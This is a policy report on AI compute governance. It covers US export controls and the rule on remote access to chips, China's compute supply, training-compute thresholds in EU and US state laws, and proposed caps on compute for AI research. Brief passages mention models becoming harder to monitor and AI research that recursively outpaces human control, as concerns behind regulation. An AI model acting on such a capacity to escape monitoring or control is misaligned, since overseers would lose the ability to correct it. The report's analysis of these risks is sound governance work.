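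A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But it could rent computing capacity, because BIS had advised that selling capacity fell outside its rules when the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese developers could therefore use chips in Malaysia that they could not import.

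### The remote-access rule

Much of that gap closed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site will provide a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese-owned company. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. A supplier counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it will happen, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The requirement also covers access through an intermediary, and remote computing power that someone uses to train or supply a model for a Chinese company.

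The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 15,832, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 30% of peak speed, that many chips would need ten months to train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and about 70 years for a run as large as Grok 4's. Splitting a job between sites doesn't get around the limit, because it applies to the total across data centres that share workloads.

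Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese-owned, directly or indirectly, and keep records of the checks. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping anything, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that starts renting chips it already has to a Chinese company above the limit needs its own licence. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

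BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of resale to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, and does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. The newsletter ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify how the rule treats US data centres but is more worried about the exemption. The company that runs the two largest Chinese-linked sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. An operator could claim that its chips serve recommendations while using them to train a language model, and BIS would have to detect this.

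### What the rule could take away

ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign compute makes up about a fifth of China's supply. Rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters, so they make up a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

China's total computing power is uncertain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and foreign rentals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later put the total at 4.6 million, of which Chinese companies rent about 1 million, or about a fifth, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Before the new rule, IFP expected rentals to reach 2.8 million by the end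 of 2027, nearly a third of a total of 8.8 million.

ChinaTalk estimated the rule's effect by modelling how much compute Chinese companies would have in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, with and without the rule. The delay is how much later they would reach a given level of compute under the rule. By the end of 2028, each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would add a bit more than a month to the delay. BIS would therefore have to stop a little over half of the rentals to extend the American lead in compute by six months. Stopping nearly all of them would extend it by 10 months or more, but generous licences or a broad reading of the recommender exemption could reduce the effect to a month or two.

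### Smuggling

Chinese companies have also obtained chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute at that time. The estimate ranges widely, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because smugglers try to leave no records.

Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the gap doesn't show which chips crossed the border. Closing the rental market may push some buyers towards smuggling, which will be hard to stop unless inspections or technology built into the chips can be used to confirm where each chip is.

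The same intermediaries can serve both markets. US officials have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent a large amount of data centre capacity in Malaysia.

### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power will equal that of about 880,000 H100s, roughly half of what OpenAI alone was using a year ago. Nvidia will make the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the four-year-old H100.

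Memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year, and with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by designing two versions of its Ascend 950 chip. One processes prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and uses slower, easily available memory. The other, the 950DT, generates answers and gets the scarce fast memory because it has to fetch the model's parameters again and again.

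DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. That is half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would equal about 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve users and has no current plans to train on them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that training on Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. But Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

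Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the buildings seemed to be running, judging partly by the moving fans on their cooling towers. Using Huawei's sales figures and assuming four months between sale and installation, they estimated that the site had about 113,000 working Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

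Comparing single sites overstates the gap between the countries. Another Inner Mongolian data centre, which ByteDance may use, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Of the AI compute installed since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one, compared with fourteen to one for the single sites.

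Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China can't make enough chips to do this. Plentiful electricity lets Huawei use chips at Horinger that need far more power for the same work, but it doesn't increase the supply of memory.

### Efficiency and distillation

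A developer that can't get more chips can try to do more with each one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the chip shortage to Chinese companies' interest in efficient open-weight models, and SemiAnalysis describes how these companies serve more users per chip, such as by processing many requests together. These methods improve China's own AI more than they narrow its gap with the United States, because many of them appear in published papers and American companies can use them on far more chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI also sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

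Through distillation, a developer that is behind can send large numbers of questions or tasks to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers, an advantage the leader doesn't have. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese developers had conducted about 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, and that MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, accounted for roughly 13 million of them. Another ChinaTalk article recounts that Anthropic described a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba that September. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

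American companies have made their models harder to distill. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Coding is difficult to protect because customers need to see the code and the actions the model takes. A Chinese developer can collect those, test which code works, and train on the successes without seeing the reasoning.

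### Seven months behind, or thirteen

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The index uses public release dates, and ChinaTalk's article on distillation suggests adding about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer before release.

IFP has estimated how far Chinese developers would lag behind American ones without distillation. It starts from the finding that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, counting what the Chinese developers rent. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. The observed lag is about half that, and IFP attributes the 6.5-month difference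 to distillation, using evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments.

ChinaTalk uses similar figures, a lag of 6 to 7 months that would be 13 to 14 if China could not follow American work closely, but argues that distillation explains only part of the difference. Labs that are behind also read about methods that already work, buy older training tasks for much less, and sometimes steal secrets. If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese progress somewhat, because there would be less new work to copy.

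Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so the 13-month figure implies that each doubling advances capability by a little over three months. If Chinese developers lost all their rented compute, a third of what they can use for frontier training, the American advantage would grow from 16-fold to 24-fold, which adds about two months by IFP's conversion. This is much less than the delay of 10 months or more that ChinaTalk's model implies for compute. The two estimates are compatible because China needs about a year to double its compute, while a doubling advances its AI models by only about three months.

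These estimates are weak evidence of how much of the gap is due to export controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins after the first controls, so it can't show how large the gap was before them. Money also affects the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, and its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some of the 16-fold difference would probably exist even if Nvidia could sell freely to China.

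### Delay against self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls emphasise how much computing power China would gain without them. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that sales of three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s have more than three times the computing power of everything Huawei will make this year.

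The opposing argument is that a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them. Huang has called China's move to Huawei hardware a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions. Both men work for companies that sell chips, but their argument has some support. Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had less reason to order 160,000 chips from Huawei, which had already caused it delays.

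The controls on finished chips create customers for Huawei, while the controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many it can serve. China's best mass-produced process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia's next chips use. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Memory should improve sooner. Nvidia's supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI projects that it will be 11 times Huawei's in 2028. So the controls may be speeding up China's chip industry while leaving it far behind for the rest of the decade.

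It is also unclear whether selling more chips would stop the shift. Beijing has told state-funded data centre projects to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Beijing has probably already decided that it wants its own chips, since it is turning away foreign ones it could legally buy.

### Enforcement in Washington

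Whether the new rule works depends a good deal on the people who enforce it. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency introducing its own rule. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. Critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion.

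The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Huang resigned days before the rule came out, during a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed. ChinaTalk reports that a week after the rule came out, Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Huang. It calls the rule a landmark but says its enforcement is now in doubt.

The rule's legal basis may also be weak. BIS had asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one, and then issued the rule without one. A data centre company that loses its Chinese tenants would have a reason to challenge the rule in court.

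Officials can restrict supply without a strong rule, though. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would provide about as much compute as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

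China can also withhold resources that the United States needs. SemiAnalysis reported that Lutnick justified resuming some Nvidia sales by saying the United States needed them to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials. A country that restricts chip exports may have to give up some control if it depends on the target country for another resource.

### What reaches Chinese users

The controls seem to affect how good Chinese models are more than how many people can use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in spring 2026 that about 237,000 H100-equivalents, running continuously, could handle all of China's inference, including chatbots, business use, recommendations and surveillance. Allowing for idle time, China would need about 431,000, roughly half of Huawei's output for the year. The estimate involves a lot of guesswork, and agent use has grown since. It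 also measures existing demand, which might be higher if compute were cheaper.

Older controls left inference relatively unrestricted. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with much less arithmetic power than the H100 but faster memory, so it could generate answers faster in some uses. In March 2025, Somala argued in *Ban the H20* that American policy limited training but left China able to run finished models. The new limit of 760 H100s is low enough to affect large services in rented data centres. Even so, 760 H100s running at 30% of peak speed could process about 4 billion tokens an hour with a 100-billion-parameter model, enough for some 80 business customers using 800,000 tokens a minute each.

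For a Chinese user, the most visible difference may be that the best domestic model performs like an American one from about seven months earlier. The gap can be wider for particular skills. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well below the newest American models at hacking. The assessment could not show whether a shortage of chips was the cause.

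There is no good comparison of a Chinese AI service before and after it lost access to chips. Export controls don't change China's rules on what chatbots may say about politics, which apply whether a model runs on Nvidia or Huawei chips.

Some people in China use American models anyway. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who offer access to Claude through proxies abroad. Some of them also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. The chips running Claude stay with Anthropic's suppliers, so export licences for hardware do little to stop this trade.

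## Do legal thresholds on training compute catch the right models?

Under a compute threshold, a developer who uses more than a set number of operations to train a model takes on legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents. Developers can still train models of any size, whereas export controls keep chips from certain buyers. The threshold picks out a few models for closer attention, and the tests are supposed to show how dangerous those models are.

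The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and three American states set theirs at 10^26. On H100s running at 30% of peak speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9 million chip-hours, which costs $14 million to $28 million at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run of 10^26 costs ten times as much. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds, while Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, which is well above them.

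### The laws as they stand

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
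| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them.

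The EU's rules also address how a company divides its compute. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires them to give appropriate resources, including compute, to the people who manage systemic risk. A rule like this might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team when executives rejected its requests for compute, although "appropriate" is even vaguer than the 20% the team was promised.

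California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a report with each new model and tell the state about safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

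New York rewrote its law before it took effect. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law closer to California's. They dropped the cost test, adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

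The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents. A large developer also can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement identifying its main owners and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the state doesn't have to approve the model first. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits starting in 2028.

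President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

### The case for counting operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, defends thresholds mostly on practical grounds. Developers have to plan a large training run around the chips they will use, so they can estimate the total compute in advance and prepare, for example by improving security. The total is also fairly hard to dispute afterwards, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. Heim and Koessler give similar reasons in a 2024 paper, quoted in Casper, Bailey and Schreier's work on compute accounting.

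A high threshold also exempts small developers. Few universities or start-ups could spend $140 million or more on a single run, and those that can are better able to afford lawyers and safety tests.

Legal thresholds on training compute rely on compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Nobody has found an amount of compute at which models become dangerous. California legislators proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in an earlier bill, SB 1047, to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, which had used about a fifth as much compute.

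The assumption that more training compute makes a model more dangerous is weakest for specialised models. Researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents. A threshold low enough to cover such tools would also cover many harmless models.

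In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker objected more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B less than a year after Falcon came out, even though Falcon has more than 20 times as many parameters.

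The models differed less in compute than in size. Meta trained its smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Meta's model took about a fifth of the compute. That is still a large reduction in seven months. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as new models come out, combined with other measures of risk.

### How to count, and how to cheat

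There is no standard method for counting training compute. Published estimates often cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's count includes everything a developer does to make the model more capable before deployment, such as generating synthetic data. The state laws include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes. Their definitions don't mention synthetic data.

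These differences can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a larger model, with 1 trillion parameters, wrote half of the 10 trillion tokens used to train the 100-billion-parameter model:

training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

writing the synthetic half: 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP

The total is 1.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the EU threshold, although the training run alone reached only 60% of it.

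Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed seven principles for closing such gaps:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of developing a model, including data generation and abandoned versions.
2. Leave out the cost of open models and datasets that others released for free.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
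4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that crossing either one triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Counting only part of a model's development can make it look very cheap. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but this left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned by distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving repeated computations and abandoned versions out of the count, which Casper and colleagues think would let developers hide much of their work. The omitted compute could be large. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending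 in 2024, though the rest was spread over many projects.

The exemptions also need rules to prevent abuse. A developer could publish a partly trained model and then claim it as an exempt free resource, so Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the developer released in about the previous six months. Safety work is harder to separate from capability work. Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests clearly qualifies for exemption, but training it to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable.

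SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's original bill covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below just one. Avoidance would be harder if exceeding either threshold were enough. For example, replacing expensive human-written data with machine-written data saves money but uses more compute, so a developer that did this to stay below the cost threshold could still exceed the compute threshold.

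Some questions about how to count training compute have no obvious answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether to count compute twice when a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, and what counts as training if a model keeps learning after its release. States could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

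Regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including those about compute.

### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. The advance came from reinforcement learning rather than the much larger pretraining run many people had expected. o1 did much better than other frontier models at maths and coding. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at both, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly would have escaped SB 1047.

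Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reasoning models made it harder for regulators to tell who was building a more powerful model and what it would be able to do. While progress came mainly from pretraining, regulators could track chips to identify the developer and use scaling laws to roughly predict the model's abilities.

The newer laws solve part of the problem by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put post-training at 10% to 20% of a model's training compute in 2025 and expected the share to grow. As it grows, the legal total will include more of the work behind a reasoning model. It will still exclude the compute a model uses while answering, which also affects what the model can do.

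Some frontier reasoning models still exceed the thresholds. Grok 4, for example, used five times the training compute that triggers duties under California's law. The models most likely to escape the thresholds are small ones with good post-training, which can improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

A regulator could lower the threshold to allow for this. But if it was worried about what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do, a 30-fold margin would put the threshold at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would cover the 100-billion-parameter model, which costs at most $17 million to train, and many of the smaller developers the threshold was meant to spare.

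### A fixed number in a changing field

Algorithms keep improving, so reaching a given level of ability takes less and less compute. Research cited by the Institute for Law & AI article found that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

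If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24, in two years. An equally capable model would then cost around $1.5 million to $3 million to train and fall far below the EU threshold.

Progress could also speed up. Frontier developers are trying to automate much of their own research, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this could produce model designs that need less training compute. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the model in the example would need only 10^23 FLOP after two years and would cost less than $300,000 to train.

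Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise it. MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, but that the Commission had not committed to a change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments that took effect in July kept the duties on general-purpose models.

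The disagreement arises partly because people want the threshold to serve two purposes, and no single number can serve both for long. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs, whose compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. After two years of these trends, a threshold that started at 10^25 operations would have to be about 10^24 for the first purpose and about 2 × 10^26 for the second.

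Supporters of thresholds can reply that the first developer to reach a dangerous ability will usually need a lot of compute, which gives regulators time to prepare for later models that reach it with less. Sastry and colleagues make a similar argument for compute controls in general. This is a good argument for a threshold that rises as the most advanced models use more compute, but such a threshold gives little protection against the later models that need less.

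One proposed solution is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. But there is no agreed way to calculate it, and the result depends on which ability one measures.

### Tests, revenue and large developers

Capability tests come closer to measuring danger. The EU already uses them as a second route. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks.

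Tests have serious problems as the only trigger, though. A developer can't run them until it has trained at least part of the model, so it can't know before training whether the law will apply. Testers use different methods and may disagree, and they can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous property brings new legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for it.

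Revenue is much easier to check, and companies already report it for other purposes. But a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it sells anything. In California, such a start-up would still have to report incidents if its model passed 10^26 FLOP, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. Their sample law applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, or plans to. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole company operates. By contrast, nothing a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory usually makes it more dangerous.

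This approach covers risks that don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, or let an insider sabotage its security systems. It might also combine many small models, each below the threshold, into a system more dangerous than any of them alone. Spending is easier to track than training methods, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

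The main weakness of a $1 billion threshold is that it would miss companies slightly behind the frontier. MiniMax and Z.ai, which spend far less than Anthropic, would probably fall below it, even though companies behind the frontier can reproduce many of its abilities within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because the threshold spares smaller companies and lets regulators concentrate their limited expertise on the largest ones.

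The state laws already mix the two approaches. A model's training compute determines who counts as a frontier developer, but many of the duties apply to the company's conduct, including how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

### Have thresholds changed any released models?

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a compute threshold led a developer to change, delay or withdraw a released model. Such an effect would be hard to detect from outside, since a company might fix a problem found in a required test without mentioning the law, or quietly keep a model just below the threshold.

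The state laws have probably had only a small effect so far. California's has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force. A $1 million fine is also small for a developer like Anthropic, which now spends more than that on compute every 15 minutes. The laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, and New York's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

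*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Blocking releases this way gives the government far more power over a model than the state laws do, but developers can't calculate in advance whether their model will pass.

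*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California released recommendations for new legislation that would include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. If those standards become law, mistakes about which models to cover will matter more.

The EU has already begun using its law to get information. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter to European leaders urges the Commission to follow up with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

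## Could the law limit how much compute goes into AI research?

Compute thresholds attach duties to large training runs, but a developer that fulfils those duties can keep training. A research compute cap would limit how much compute a company may use to make its models more capable. Proposals for such limits multiplied in the second half of 2026, after employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for help.

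### The pacing letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried about AI that does AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and its most dramatic form an intelligence explosion.

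The signatories of the open letter that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

They did not specify what the tools would be. In a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

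### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project published a set of options, *How to pace the US frontier*, about a week after the letter. The main option would limit research indirectly, by reserving most of a company's compute for other uses. Frontier companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including experiments, training runs and AI agents that do research.

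This would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which devoted at most about a third of its compute spending to customers, paying and free, in the first half of 2026. The group is confident that limits this strict would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether to start sooner. If the danger seemed close, the government could begin with a temporary pause, which would reserve all compute for customers and leave idle whatever they didn't need.

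It is hard to decide what counts toward the safety share, because a regulator knows less about the research than the company does, and much of it makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish this research. If a company used its safety allocation to find a better training method, it would pay for all the chip-hours but gain no lead, because its rivals could copy the method for free. An auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published its code and results.

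If companies had to publish everything, though, they might keep their best code and newest methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused it all for capabilities research, and raise the share to 25% once the rules worked.

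Companies could also misuse the customer share. A developer might sell compute to a friendly firm, have the firm generate training data with it, and buy the data. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and have auditors inside the company check for them. A company could still prepare by generating large amounts of training data before the limits took effect.

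### A share of a growing fleet

A percentage limit gets looser as a company buys more chips. Suppose a company spends 50% of its compute on capabilities research, and the law cuts this to 5%. If the company's fleet doubles every year, the 5% share will equal the original amount of compute after *t* years, where

0.05 × 2^*t* = 0.50

*t* = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years

A fleet growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's AI compute, would grow tenfold in 2.4 years. If it grew fourfold a year, as forecasters expected Anthropic's to do in 2026, it would take 1.7 years. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages, but someone would have to keep tightening them just to hold research compute constant.

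An absolute cap wouldn't rise when companies bought more chips. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting compute for AI research to 10% of what companies were using at the end of 2026, or to zero. Better algorithms would still let researchers do more with the same chips.

The choice between a percentage limit and an absolute cap also affects competition. A percentage limit preserves the larger company's advantage. Using Epoch AI's December 2025 estimates, 5% of OpenAI's fleet would be about 87,000 H100-equivalents, while 5% of SpaceXAI's would be about 31,000. If every company had the same absolute cap, that advantage would shrink and smaller developers could catch up.

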